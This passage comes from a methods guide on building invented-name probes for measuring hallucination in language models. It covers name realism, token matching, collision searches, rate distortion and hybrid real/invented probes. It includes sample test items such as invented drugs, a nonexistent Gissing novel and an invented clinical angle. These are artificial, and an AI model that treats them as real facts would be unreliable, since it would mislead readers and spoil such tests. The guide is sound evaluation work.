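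One of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from the same developer as the model that drafted the names. Tighidet and colleagues point out that acceptance of a name depended on web searches, human review and automatic rule checks, regardless of the model under test. Those checks can catch real names and broken rules, but they can't show whether the names are unusually familiar to a related model. This limitation matters less in MemoReason, where the document describes every entity, than in a fictitious-entity probe, where the model is given only the name.

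Models also often suggest names made from common words, which real organizations use too. Storyhouse, the invented Hong Kong bookstore in HalluLens, shares its name with an arts center in Chester, England. Adding the city and type of business to the question helps, but a more unusual name would have avoided the problem.

### Grading names by realism

All the methods above try to make every name convincing. Researchers at Germany's Helmholtz Centre instead varied the realism deliberately. Their 200 invented bacteria range from "Crimson Horizon", which doesn't sound like a microbe, to "Luminaricella splendens", which has the two-part Latin form of a species name. Its first word has the same ending as *Salmonella* and *Legionella*.

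A gradient like this can show whether a model declines because it lacks information about a name or because the name looks wrong. If a model rejects "Crimson Horizon" but describes "Luminaricella splendens", its caution may depend on the form of the name. A test made only of obvious inventions would overstate how cautious that model is.

A tester can build a gradient of realism by starting with an English phrase, then using a single Latin-sounding word, then a two-part name with suitable endings. Ideally each step would change only one feature, but this is hard to do. "Crimson Horizon" and "Luminaricella splendens" differ in language, familiarity of the words and probably length in tokens, so a difference in the answers has several possible causes. Both words in the realistic name also suggest light, so a model that says the bacterium glows may just be translating the name.

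### Measuring whether the names look real

Testers who have spent a day inventing names are poor judges of them. Jung and Gonen asked two fluent English speakers to rate samples of their invented terms and entities, along with rare real ones, for plausibility and specificity on five-point scales. A plausible name looked realistic and well formed, and a specific one seemed to refer to something particular, unlike "purple vegetable".

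| What the raters judged | Invented, mean | Rare real, mean | p-value | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms, plausibility | 3.89 | 3.50 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Terms, specificity | 3.06 | 3.25 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Entities, plausibility | 3.71 | 4.29 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Entities, specificity | 2.64 | 3.62 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

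Jung and Gonen found no significant difference in plausibility between their invented terms and rare real ones. This is weak evidence that the terms are equally convincing, because the raters hardly agreed on which were plausible. The study also used only 10 real terms and 12 real entities, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Jung and Gonen also describe the entities as comparably plausible, but the invented ones scored 0.58 points lower, and a larger sample might have confirmed the gap.

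The finding that the invented entities are less specific is better supported, since the raters agreed most on that scale. It also fits the way Jung and Gonen made the names. "Methods in Intelligent Human" resembles a conference title but has no recognizable subject. A model may respond to such a vague name differently than to a precise one, for example by describing the general topic.

Rare real terms scored only 3.50 for plausibility, so a tester shouldn't aim for a perfect score with invented names. A better target is the range that real names of the same kind receive from the same raters, who should see both sets mixed together without labels.

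A language model can rate many more names. The Gemini ratings that Lu and colleagues used as statistical controls ran from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- whether the name seemed to denote an entity at all
- how much it looked like a nonsense word
- how much it looked like something from the real world
- how much it looked like something from fiction
- how well it fit the category

Gemini had no web search. It saw the name, the category and the type of fact in question, but not the tested models' answers. Hiding the answers matters because a rater who knows which names produced fabrications may start to see those names as more realistic.

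Such ratings are easy enough to collect before a test as well as after it. A tester could discard names that score well below real ones, or choose sets of invented companies and invented drugs with similar average scores. A small sample of human ratings is still useful, particularly in fields such as medicine, where a specialist can spot a wrong name that a general reader would accept.

### Matching length in tokens

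Invented names can differ from real ones in how a model's tokenizer divides them, which human readers barely notice. Tokenizers often store common words or names as a single token but split unfamiliar ones into several, so an invented surname may take more tokens than a famous one with the same number of letters.

Brzezinka's test of the Bielik models shows that rough matching may not remove the difference. The invented athletes had about as many tokens as the famous ones, but token length alone still separated the two groups with AUROC scores of 0.681 and 0.612. AUROC is the score introduced earlier, for which guessing gives 0.5. For token length it is

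$$\text{AUROC} = P(L_{\text{invented}} > L_{\text{real}}) + \frac{1}{2}P(L_{\text{invented}} = L_{\text{real}})$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in a randomly chosen name. The measures of internal activity did far better on the same task, so length could not account for most of that result. It could still account for some of it, and a smaller effect in another study might come entirely from length.

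A tester can calculate this score before running any model. Suppose four real names have 3, 4, 4 and 5 tokens, and four invented ones have 4, 5, 5 and 6. Of the 16 possible pairs of a real and an invented name, the invented name is longer in 11 and equal in length in 4, so the score is (11 + 2)/16, or 0.81. Replacing the six-token name with a three-token one lowers the score to 0.59. With a larger pool, the tester can keep replacing names until the score is close to 0.5, or choose an invented name of the same length for each real one.

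The token count has to come from the tested model's own tokenizer. Names that match for one model may not match for another, so a test of several models needs either a compromise or a separate check for each. Lu and colleagues instead controlled statistically for the length of the name and of the whole question, measured in characters or words, and their main correlation barely changed. This is easier than matching when a test already exists, but characters and words are rough substitutes for tokens.

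### Names that answer the question or expose themselves

Whether a name reveals too much depends on the question. "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", one of PhantomBench's more convincing names, doesn't help a model guess when the festival began. But it makes "Melbourne" the obvious answer to where the festival takes place, and that answer would probably be correct if the festival existed. PhantomBench asks both kinds of question about its events, so the same name can be a good item in one part of the test and a poor one in another.

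Testers can check a name by showing it to a few people with the question and asking them to guess the answer. If they independently give the same answer, the name or question is supplying it, and the tester can change the name or ask about something else. The check won't remove guesses that come from the category alone, such as "United States" for the country of an unknown landmark, but it will catch a city, ingredient or disease hidden in the name.

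The wording of an invented name can also show that it is fake. Some names break the rules of their category, as "Hama Battle of Fort" does. Others contain a contradiction, such as a triathlon at a shooting championship. A model that flags these items is responding to the faulty wording, and it may still fabricate details about a better name. The tester can look for such faults by mixing invented names with rare real ones and asking people who know the field to pick out the inventions. The tester should then drop any invented name that nearly everyone identifies.

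Invented names can be recognizable as a group even when each one is convincing. If every invented company ends in "Systems" and no real one does, the ending alone distinguishes them. This has little effect on a model that sees one question at a time, but it can mislead a researcher who trains a classifier to detect unknown names. Choosing real names with the same range of formats as the invented ones prevents this.

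### Building five names for a drug

Suppose a hospital wants to test whether an assistant will invent doses by asking, "What is the usual adult dose of [drug]?" Realistic drug names are hard to invent because the international system for naming medicines gives related drugs shared endings. An invented name may look wrong without such an ending, but adding one suggests which drugs it is related to.

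The tester creates one name with each method and reviews the names before using them to test any model. Dropping names after reading the answers would let the tester choose the result.

| Name | How the tester made it | What the name suggests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluvosartan | Front of fluvoxamine, end of losartan | A drug for high blood pressure | Keep |
| Digoxepin | Letter chain fitted to digoxin and doxepin | A misspelling of digoxin | Reject |
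| Torimadine | Parts from a fixed pool | Little, apart from a likeness to amantadine | Keep |
| Cardiocalmine | Suggestion from a language model | A drug that calms the heart | Reject |
| Penrovastine | Imitation of real generic names, for the realistic end of a gradient | Possibly an antihistamine, like azelastine | Keep |

"Digoxepin" fails as a probe because it is too close to the names of real drugs, such as the heart medicine digoxin. An assistant that asked whether the user meant digoxin would be responding well. If it gave the dose of digoxin without comment, it would be making a dangerous error, but it would be misreading the name rather than inventing a dose for an unknown drug. The hospital might want to test for that error too, using a separate set of names that resemble those of real drugs.

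The name "Cardiocalmine" makes the drug's purpose obvious and sounds more like a supplement than a prescription drug. A model might decline to answer because the name looks like marketing, and that refusal would be little evidence of how the model handles an unfamiliar generic name.

The invented drug name "fluvosartan" is a poor choice for a question about what the drug is for, because it shares its ending with losartan and related drugs, which treat high blood pressure. It stays in the probe set for questions about dose. Real drugs with that ending have quite different doses, so an assistant that answers "50 mg once daily" did not get the number from the name.

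The tester now counts the tokens in the three remaining names and finds real drugs with similar token counts for comparison. The tester still needs to search drug registers for all three, since names that look this ordinary may already be in use.

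## Checking that an invented name belongs to nothing real

A search for real namesakes is more conclusive for some kinds of entity than for others. Official lists cover generic drugs and many species, and a name's absence from a good list is strong evidence that nothing real has it. A search can therefore establish a good deal about the hospital's three remaining drug names. No list covers all private individuals, so a search can't show that nobody has a particular name.

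### What nonexistence means for each kind of thing

Invented names for bacteria are the easiest to check. A new species name becomes official only when it appears in one particular journal, and public databases collect those names. A tester can therefore compare an invented name with a nearly complete record, although researchers sometimes use informal names that never reach it. Generic drug names are almost as easy to check because the World Health Organization publishes lists of them, but brand names and companies' internal code names need separate searches.

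Invented animal and plant names are harder to check. Bang and colleagues searched for their recombined species names in ITIS, a taxonomic database that they describe as holding over 145,000 records, and considered further web searches unnecessary. Biologists have described roughly two million species, so a database of that size leaves many out. The check is convincing for "Passer corax", because there are only about 11,000 bird species and ornithologists have catalogued them well, but it would be much weaker for an invented beetle. Recombination also makes accidental matches more likely than they seem, because many genera share second words such as *lusitanica* ("Portuguese").

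Towns and companies also have registers, but these are incomplete. A place database may lack a hamlet, and a one-person business called Dalete Systems may not have to register anywhere. Events and concepts mostly have no register at all, since anyone can hold a conference or coin a term without registering it. With superheroes, the risk is that an invented name already belongs to another fictional superhero, not to something real.

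Testers therefore usually have to settle for the narrower claim that no public source describes something that has the name and fits the question. By that standard, the Storyhouse arts center in Chester does not prevent testers from asking about a Hong Kong bookstore of the same name. Questions about invented works by real authors are hybrid probes and need a different kind of proof.

Whether a thing exists is also a separate question from whether a model has read about it. A drug named last month exists, but a model trained last year cannot know about it, so any dose the model gives is still made up. A name from an obscure online story may belong to nothing real and still be in the training data. Registers help check whether a thing exists, and searches of training text help check whether the model has seen its name, but a clean result from one is weak evidence about the other.

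### Comparing the checks

| Check | Where testers have used it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register or word list | Species, drugs, diseases, places, ordinary words | New entries, minor or local things, discarded names |
| Exact search of a large text collection | The terms and entities in PhantomBench | Later coinages, other spellings, other word orders |
| Web search | The businesses, events and brands in HalluLens | Things without an indexed page, pages in other languages |
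| Encyclopedia lookup with near matching | All the subjects in SyntHal | Anything too minor for an encyclopedia |

Registers work best when the tester chooses one for each kind of name. Dies and colleagues describe this approach for the names built from letter chains. The names' creators checked cities and countries against GeoNames, a public database of places, and drugs and diseases against biomedical databases, then searched the web for all of them. They compared invented nouns with several English word lists.

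Testers have to check invented city names against a full register of places, not just the list of real cities used to create them. The real cities in that dataset all had at least 30,000 inhabitants, so a tester who compared new names only with those cities would keep "Ravena", which is the name of a much smaller village in New York State.

### What an exact search leaves out

Jung and Gonen searched Dolma, a 2.3-trillion-token collection of web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopedias that they also used to identify rare concepts. They looked for each name in four casings (as generated, all capitals, title case and all lower case) and discarded any name that matched even once. This test is strict, and a program can run it on tens of thousands of names.

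The search depends on the exact string, however. For a term generated in lower case, such as "levamisole dermatitis", the four casings produce only three different strings, and none is "Levamisole dermatitis", the form the term would take at the start of a sentence. The search also doesn't connect plurals with their singulars, so a check for "myelopathy carcinomas" would miss a text about one "myelopathy carcinoma".

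Word order is a bigger problem. One of the invented natural disasters in PhantomBench is "Ava Tropical depression". Cyclone Ava struck Madagascar in January 2018, well within the period Dolma covers. The name presumably passed the check because nobody writes it in that order. A model that responds with the date and path of Cyclone Ava has interpreted a garbled name sensibly, but its response counts as a hallucination under the benchmark's rules.

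Dolma also stops in 2023, as Jung and Gonen acknowledge, so searching it cannot reveal a term coined in 2024. The training data of models released in late 2026 may well include that term. Dolma was the pre-training data for one of the tested models, OLMo-7B, so a name with no matches was absent from that model's pre-training data, at least in the four forms searched. For every other model, Dolma is only a large sample of the kind of text that its developers probably used.

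### Searching the web

A web search covers newer material and needs no storage. Jung and Gonen suggest it for smaller sets of names. Bang and colleagues used the Brave search API to check names that language models had proposed. Nutter and colleagues searched the web for each of their made-up people, companies, places and objects and found no matches.

The tester can search for the invented name alone or together with its description. A search for "Storyhouse" alone brings up the arts center, while a search that adds "bookstore" and "Hong Kong" does not. Searching only for the bare name would discard usable items. Searching only for the full description could miss a famous namesake that a model might describe anyway, and it takes little effort to run both searches.

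A search can return nothing for a real thing if the thing is private, its page is new, or its page is in another language or script. An English search for an invented Russian town should include the Cyrillic spelling, and a search for an invented Chinese company should include plausible characters for the name. Search engines also change their indexes and sometimes return loose matches, so it is better to save the query, the date and the first page of results than a count of results.

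### Near matches

Lu and colleagues audited SyntHal after building it. For each subject, they looked for a Wikipedia article with exactly that name as its title, searched Wikipedia for the name in quotation marks, and searched the labels and alternative names in Wikidata. To find near matches, they removed punctuation and spaces, ignored case, and computed the similarity between the invented name and each candidate. They marked a name as ambiguous if the similarity was above 0.93.

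The audit found that five of the 3,000 prompts, all about superheroes, used names that matched or resembled existing entries. "Captain Lake" and "Captain Lara" were exact matches. "Captain Kasi", which appeared in two prompts, was close to "Captain Käsig", and "Captain Sali" was close to "Captain Salim". Lu and colleagues kept all five prompts because so few could hardly change their results.

A threshold of 0.93 is stricter than it sounds, particularly for short names. One common measure of similarity is

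$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of letters that match in order and $T$ is the total number of letters in the two names. Ignoring the space and the accent, "Captain Kasi" has 11 letters and "Captain Käsig" has 12, and 11 of them match, so the similarity is 22/23, or 0.96. But "candigemia", one letter away from candidemia, scores only 18/20, or 0.90, and would pass as clean. With this measure, a name that differs from a real one by a single substituted letter reaches 0.93 only if it has at least 15 letters.

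A tester who checks single-word names should use a lower threshold and have a person review the flagged results. This matters most for drugs and diseases, where a model may reasonably take an invented name for a misspelling of a real one.

The audit's main weakness is its source rather than its threshold, because most companies, products and people never get an encyclopedia entry. An audit that finds 99.8% of prompts clean has usefully shown that few of the names belong to something notable, but more of them could belong to real things that have no entry.

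### How a few real names distort the rate

Suppose that a share $c$ of the supposedly invented names belong to real things. Let $h$ be the model's fabrication rate on the names that really are invented, and let $a$ be the share of the real ones about which it gives details. The judge model assumes that every name is invented, so it scores all of those details as fabrication. The test then reports

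$$\text{observed rate} = (1-c)h + ca$$

If 5% of the names are real, the true fabrication rate is 2%, and the model answers 90% of the questions about real things, the result is

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.064$$

The measured fabrication rate is 6.4%, more than three times the true rate. Out of 1,000 answers, the test would count 64 as fabrications, including 45 about things that exist.

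The error is $c(a-h)$, so it shrinks as the true rate $h$ approaches $a$. A model that fabricates 80% of the time would score 80.5% on the same list. Name checks that suffice for a model that fabricates often may therefore be inadequate for one that rarely does.

Collisions can even reverse a ranking. A second model that fabricates twice as often, at 4%, but answers only 30% of the questions about real things would score 5.3% on this list. That looks better than the first model's 6.4%, but only because the first model answers more of the questions about real things, and those answers are counted as fabrications.

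The size of $a$ depends on what kinds of real people or things share the invented names. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models to describe 4,685 people and things, each identified by a short clause. A judge model counted an entity as recognized only if the answer included a specific, correct fact that the question did not reveal. On average, models recognized 12% of gold medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 40% of working researchers and 87% of open-source software projects. The score for fictional people was at most 2%.

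These figures allow a rough estimate. If a model recognizes a share $r$ of the real things and treats the rest as it treats invented ones, then $a = r + (1-r)h$. The table keeps $c$ at 5% and $h$ at 2%.

| The real names belong to things like | Share recognized | Observed fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medalists | 12% | 2.6% |
| Working researchers | 40% | 4.0% |
| Open-source software projects | 87% | 6.3% |

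A collision with an obscure person barely affects the rate, while collisions with well-known software triple it. These estimates are approximate because Li and Shi identified each entity correctly and invited the models to say "unknown", and a probe may do neither. They still suggest that time spent looking for well-known namesakes will improve the result more than time spent looking for obscure ones.

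The tester also needs a rough estimate of $c$, because a method that often produces real names will leave more of them on the list after checking. Checks for real matches cut one list of 500 city names, invented with letter chains, to 219. If all 281 rejected names were real and the checks caught 95% of the real names on the original list, they missed about 15, which is almost 7% of the names that remained.

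Checking a sample of the surviving names by hand gives a better estimate, but the sample must be large for the estimate to be precise. If a careful search of 200 names finds no collisions, the true share of names that collide could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. For the model in the first example, that share of collisions could add 1.3 percentage points to a true fabrication rate of 2%.

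### Filtering by the tested model's belief

It is a mistake to screen names for a fabrication test by asking the tested model whether each one is real and dropping those it accepts, because this removes the names most likely to make the model fail.

Nutter and colleagues used such a filter for a different purpose. After their web search, they measured the probability that the unmodified models assigned to each candidate being real. They dropped any made-up or fictional entity to which a model assigned 50% or more, and would have dropped any real one to which a model assigned 50% or less. Five of their 156 candidates failed, all on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024. Four were made-up and one was fictional.

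The filter suited Nutter and colleagues' study of the effects of further training, which needed entities that the model classified correctly at the start. The same list would mislead anyone measuring how often the model takes invented names for real ones. Llama misjudged 4 of the original 51 made-up names, or 7.8%, but the filter removed those 4, so the rate for the remaining 47 is zero by construction.

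Using a different model as the filter is less circular but probably causes a milder version of the same problem, because a name that fools one model may fool others.

A model's output can still be a useful lead. If Llama classifies a made-up company as real, the tester can search for the company again more carefully and drop it only if an outside source confirms that it exists. Answers can also provide leads after the test has run. If several models from different developers name the same founder for an invented company, the company may be real and the tester's search may have missed it. The models may also have guessed the founder from the company's name, so their agreement justifies another search but not removing the item.

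### People's names

Seven of the 15 kinds of fact in SyntHal, covering 1,400 of its 3,000 prompts, are about people. One of these invented people, "Emily Brown", shares her name with many real people, including a professional ice hockey player for the Seattle Torrent. The audit still classed every personal name as clean. Even if the encyclopedia searches had flagged the hockey player, they would have missed any Emily Brown without a public page.

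Suppose a tester asks what sport Emily Brown plays and a model answers "ice hockey". The answer is true of a real person, but SyntHal's rubric would still count it as a hallucination. The small models in that study probably knew little about most people with common names, so the effect on its results may be slight. The effect would be larger for a model with broader knowledge.

Adding a description can distinguish an invented person from real people with the same name. Li and Shi separate people who share a name by giving each person's role, affiliation and field, and their judge gives no credit for a biography of the wrong person. A fabrication test could ask about "Emily Brown, who studies glaciers at the Ixalara Institute", using an organization made up by Nutter and colleagues. A real person is very unlikely to fit this description. If the model replies that she plays hockey, it has confused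 two people, which the tester may want to record separately from invention. If the institute were real, the question would be a hybrid probe.

A description that distinguishes the invented person from real people with the same name protects the measurement better than it protects those people. The model may respond to a probe by making up claims about the named person, and some of those claims may be damaging. If a tester asks what Emily Brown went to prison for and publishes the answers, false accusations appear next to a name that real women have.

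An unusual name is less likely to belong to a real person, but if it does, a false claim is more serious because the name identifies that person, which a common name like "Emily Brown" wouldn't. Mistral Small 3 answered that "Busu Bobaka" was a YouTuber, which would have been harmless even if somebody had that name. If the question asks about crimes, though, a tester can't rely on the model to invent something so mild.

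The simplest precaution is to leave people out. Jung and Gonen removed them from one of their source lists, which also contained places and creative works. If a test must include people, the tester can ask about harmless facts, such as what instrument someone plays or what their profession is, rather than crimes, illnesses or misconduct. The tester can also keep real employers and hometowns out of the questions and replace the names before publishing any answers.

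### A checking procedure

The following procedure combines these checks, using the hospital's drug names as an example. The tester should finish the first seven steps before giving the names to any model being tested.

1. Write down what would count as a collision. For the hospital this might be "any medicine, on sale, withdrawn or in trials, with this generic or brand name".
2. Search the full registers for that kind of thing, including withdrawn and superseded names. For "fluvosartan" these would be the World Health Organization's lists, the drug databases of the main regulators and a register of clinical trials. Note the version and date of each.
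3. Search for variants as well. Remove accents and hyphens, swap singular and plural, change the word order, and try other scripts where they apply. Have a person read the near matches.
4. Search the web for the exact name by itself, then for the name with its type and place. Use a second search engine for the names that come back clean.
5. Search a large text collection if one is available, above all if the tested model trained on it.
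6. Replace every name with a match or a doubtful near match. Lu and colleagues could afford to keep their five, but a tester with a generator can easily make five more.
7. Test the checks themselves by running 50 obscure real drugs through the same steps. If the steps find 45 of them, roughly one real name in ten is getting through, and the tester can estimate how many remain in the list.
8. Freeze the list with its date, and keep the saved searches with it.
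9. Repeat the searches on the day of each later test and again before publishing. Record the new date even if nothing has changed.

The recheck matters because an invented drug name can later become the name of a real drug. If "torimadine" turns up in a register next spring, results from models trained before then can stand, because there was nothing about the drug for those models to learn. For newer models, the tester should drop the name permanently, then recompute the older models' rates without it so that the comparison uses the same list. A search may also turn up the test's own published names. That is leakage rather than collision, and the tester has to open the page to tell the two apart.

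## Pairing a real entity with an invented work or detail

A hybrid probe is a question that joins a real entity to an invented work, attribute or event, such as "What is the plot of George Gissing's novel *The Lodgers of Tallow Row*?" Gissing was a Victorian novelist, but he wrote no such book. To answer well, a model has to detect the invented part of the question while recognizing the rest.

The same pairing also occurs outside tests. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classifies 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. One is for a nonexistent paper, "Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2", and apparently names Neel Nanda, who published related work in 2023, as its author. It was the only one of the 100 whose main fault was a plausible but invented title, so the sample is no evidence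 that such citations are common. But they are hard to spot because the title suits the author.

### Types of hybrid probe

| Real half and invented half | Example | What the real half offers a model | How to check the invented half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and book | "What is the plot of George Gissing's novel *The Lodgers of Tallow Row*?" | A period, a setting, typical characters | A scholarly bibliography of the author |
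| Court and case | "What did the Supreme Court of Ohio decide in *Marrable v. Tessock Freight*?" | Likely legal issues, judges' names | The court's own records |
| City and business | "Tell me about Storyhouse, a bookstore in Hong Kong." | Districts, streets, local tastes | Business registers, maps, web searches |
| Clinical picture and disease or test | "A patient has fever, joint pain and a positive velorin test. What is the treatment?" | The usual treatment for those symptoms | Medical databases and disease classifications |

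The clinical question differs from the others because it is about the patient, not the invented test. A model could recommend a sensible treatment for fever and joint pain without mentioning the test. That answer isn't fabrication, because it makes no claim about the test, but it isn't abstention either, because the model never indicates that the test is unknown. Testers who use clinical questions need to count such answers separately.

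Hybrid probes also differ in whether facts about the real half are enough to reject them. The PhantomBench names from Jung and Gonen include a "Polish Amarante municipal election", which a model can recognize as wrong if it has learned that Amarante is a town in Portugal. Nothing about Hong Kong, however, rules out a bookstore named Storyhouse. Rejecting the election shows that a model can use a fact it has learned, while declining to describe the bookstore shows that it can acknowledge missing information. A score that combines both kinds of probe would be hard to interpret.

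### Why the real half matters

A real name may make fabrication more likely because recognizing the name can override the model's tendency to decline to answer. The studies of this effect inside Gemma 2 2B and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not test real authors paired with invented works, so it is only a prediction that Gissing's name would have this effect.

The real entity also gives the model material for an answer. Gissing published most of his novels between 1880 and 1903, and many are about poor people in London. A model can therefore give a plausible year, setting and plot for *The Lodgers of Tallow Row* without any information about it. If the question names an invented author instead, the model can use only the title.

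*Refusing the Impossible* documents fabricated programming answers that contain real material. In 18% of the fabrications about plausible invented names, the model wrote real code and attached the invented name to it. Checking software registries would not catch this, because everything the code depends on exists. When asked to implement an invented "Hirsch-Tanaka" method, gpt-oss 120B, an open model from 2025, wrote a description in the style of a research paper and credited the method to a mix of real and invented authors. Models can evidently bring in real people and techniques when the question mentions none, so the real entity in a hybrid probe probably only makes such material easier to find.

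A well-known real entity could also lower fabrication. A model that knows all of Gissing's novels has grounds to say that *The Lodgers of Tallow Row* isn't one of them. If so, fabrication would be most common when the model knows enough about the author to write something plausible but not enough to rule the book out.

### Invented businesses and events in real places

Bang and colleagues found such a pattern in HalluLens, although their paper contradicts itself about the direction. They had language models invent names for six types of business in 90 cities and six types of event in 90 countries. They sorted the places into three groups by how often their names appear in a large collection of digitized books, and compared the average fabrication rate in each group. All the tested models were from 2024.

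The rate was lowest for places with a middling number of mentions according to the main text, but highest according to the appendix's description of the results figure. Both passages explain why models declined less and fabricated more for these places, which makes sense only if the rate was highest, so "lowest" is almost certainly a slip.

Bang and colleagues' explanation is that models can detect when they have little information about a rarely mentioned place, and have enough about a famous one to recognize that something there doesn't exist. For places in between, models are uncertain how much information they have and tend to answer. This is plausible for events, since a model may have a good deal of information about the natural disasters of a large country. It is less convincing for shops, because no model is likely to have information about every bookstore in a major city. Bang and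 colleagues describe the pattern for businesses and events together, so it could come mostly from events.

The invented names are another possible cause. The models invented separate names for each place, so business names in one group of cities may have sounded more ordinary than those in another. A tester could avoid this by using the same name everywhere, asking about a bookstore called Storyhouse in Hong Kong, then in a less famous city, then in a small town. The tester would have to check that no real bookstore in each place has that name.

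HalluLens also allows a rough comparison between questions that name a real place and questions that don't. All 13 models fabricated less often on the set made up mostly of businesses and events in real places than on the set of recombined species and medicine names. GPT-4o's rates were 19% and 66%. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the published rates contradict it.) A real place in the question therefore doesn't guarantee a high fabrication rate. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the place, because businesses and events differ from species and medicines in many other ways, and the recombined names, such as "Passer corax", also have real parts.

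### Invented details in clinical questions

A study of orthodontics comes closer to a direct comparison. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions in May and June 2026. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which is among the leading models of late 2026. Each model answered each question once, without web access or a system prompt.

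Allaf and Ozcan put an invention in 45 of their 100 questions. In 25 of these, the invention was a detail in a realistic clinical question. The details included a nonexistent system of braces listed among real ones, a made-up index for analyzing X-rays of the head, and an invented reference credited to a real author. The other 20 were about the invention itself.

Allaf and Ozcan focused on answers that could change a patient's treatment if a clinician acted on them. By their definition, 31 of the 125 answers to questions with an invented detail were clinically consequential (24.8%), as were 29 of the 100 answers to questions about the invention itself (29.0%). They conclude that the models behaved almost identically in the two groups, but a breakdown by topic makes this doubtful.

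| Questions | Number with an invention | Answers from five models | Clinically consequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detail: materials and appliances | 9 | 45 | 3 (7%) |
| Invented detail: head measurements and biomechanics | 8 | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Invented detail: cases and landmark studies | 8 | 40 | 0 (0%) |
| Invention as the subject | 20 | 100 | 29 (29%) |

The 24.8% is an average of 70%, 7% and 0%, and the differences come partly from the scoring rules. Nearly all the consequential answers were about invented protocols, concepts or equations. Allaf and Ozcan put invented references, people and trials in a less serious category, whatever the model wrote about them. The models could therefore have described an invented reference by a real author in detail and still scored 0% for landmark studies.

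To count, an answer also had to have at least 500 characters and match none of 36 hedging patterns. Of the 65 answers that were long enough and concerned an invention of the serious kind, 57 (88%) matched none of the patterns. Since most eligible answers counted, the similar totals for the two groups may mostly reflect how many inventions of the serious kind each group contained. The 88% is an uncertain estimate of the fabrication rate, because a long answer denying that a protocol existed would count unless its wording matched one of the patterns.

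Across all 45 questions that contained an invention, Claude Opus 4.5 hedged in 42% of its answers and Llama 3.3 70B in 9%. These figures combine questions about invented details with questions about invented subjects.

A better comparison would use the same invention in both kinds of question. For example, a tester could invent a "Marlow-Venn angle" and ask these two questions:

- "What does the Marlow-Venn angle measure?"
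- "A 12-year-old's upper front teeth project 7 mm beyond the lower ones, and the Marlow-Venn angle is 31 degrees. Which treatment would you recommend?"

If a model declines to define the angle but uses it to choose a treatment, the clinical setting has probably made it accept something it would otherwise have questioned. If it recommends a treatment based only on the position of the teeth, it has ignored the angle rather than made anything up. The tester could put each of 50 invented measurements in both kinds of question and compare fabrication rates without the differences in subject that affect Allaf and Ozcan's groups.

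### Crossing real and invented authors and works

Itai and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the name of the entity. The same approach can isolate the effect of a real author. Making the author and the title each either real or invented gives four questions.

| Question | Good answer |
|---|---|
| In what year did George Gissing publish the novel *New Grub Street*? | 1891 |
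| In what year did George Gissing publish the novel *The Lodgers of Tallow Row*? | I have no record of a Gissing novel with that title. |
| In what year did Alfred Pellstone publish the novel *New Grub Street*? | George Gissing wrote *New Grub Street*, which came out in 1891. |
| In what year did Alfred Pellstone publish the novel *The Lodgers of Tallow Row*? | I have no record of this author or novel. |

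Alfred Pellstone and *The Lodgers of Tallow Row* are inventions. Each comparison between the questions changes one name and keeps the other.

| Name that changes | Name that stays the same | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Gissing or Pellstone | *The Lodgers of Tallow Row* | Whether a real author makes fabrication about an invented novel more likely |
| *New Grub Street* or *The Lodgers of Tallow Row* | Gissing | Whether the model can tell an author's real novel from an invented one |
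| Gissing or Pellstone | *New Grub Street* | Whether the model notices a wrong author |
| *New Grub Street* or *The Lodgers of Tallow Row* | Pellstone | Whether a real title makes the model more likely to accept an invented author |

The comparison between the two authors of *The Lodgers of Tallow Row* is the direct test of a hybrid probe against a fully invented one. Suppose a tester writes 100 sets like this, each with different names, and records whether the model fabricates an answer about each invented novel:

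| Result for the invented novel | Sets |
|---|---|
| Fabrication with both authors | 18 |
| Fabrication with the real author only | 22 |
| Fabrication with the invented author only | 7 |
| Fabrication with neither | 53 |

The fabrication rate is 40% with real authors and 25% with invented ones. The effect of the real author depends only on the sets in which the two answers differ:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{n_{\text{real only}} - n_{\text{invented only}}}{n} = \frac{22 - 7}{100} = 0.15$$

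Here $n$ is the number of sets. Naming a real author raises fabrication by 15 percentage points. Since each title appears with both authors, an unusually convincing title can't explain the difference by itself.

The question that credits *New Grub Street* to Pellstone needs its own scoring because the novel exists and the question has a useful answer. A model that replies "1891" gives the right year but doesn't correct the false attribution, while one that calls Pellstone a Victorian novelist fabricates a fact about him. Counting both answers as fabrication would hide this difference.

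The four questions can't show whether a real author's name raises fabrication because the model recognizes it or because the author's career supplies material for an answer. Gissing's career narrows down the likely year of a novel but helps little with the name of a character's landlady, so testing both details would help separate the two explanations. Recognition is the likelier cause if his name raises fabrication about equally for both, while the material probably matters more if the increase is mainly for the year.

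A model may know Charles Dickens's novels well enough to reject an invented one, so a test that uses only Dickens might lead researchers to conclude that naming a real author reduces fabrication. Including famous authors, moderately known ones like Gissing, and obscure ones would show whether fabrication is highest for the moderately known group, as it apparently was for places in HalluLens.

The tester should ask each question in a new conversation. Otherwise, a model that has just credited *New Grub Street* to Gissing may be more likely to reject the next question's attribution to Pellstone. The invented authors' names should also suit the period.

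### Proving that the invented half is invented

An invented name can pass the general collision checks and still fail in a hybrid probe, because real authors often have obscure works. For example, Gissing wrote short stories for American newspapers as a young man, and scholars identified some of them only decades after his death. A tester who invents a Gissing story cannot be sure that no forgotten story has that title. An invented novel is safer, because scholars have catalogued his novels thoroughly. Living authors are riskier, since they may publish a book with the invented title after the test.

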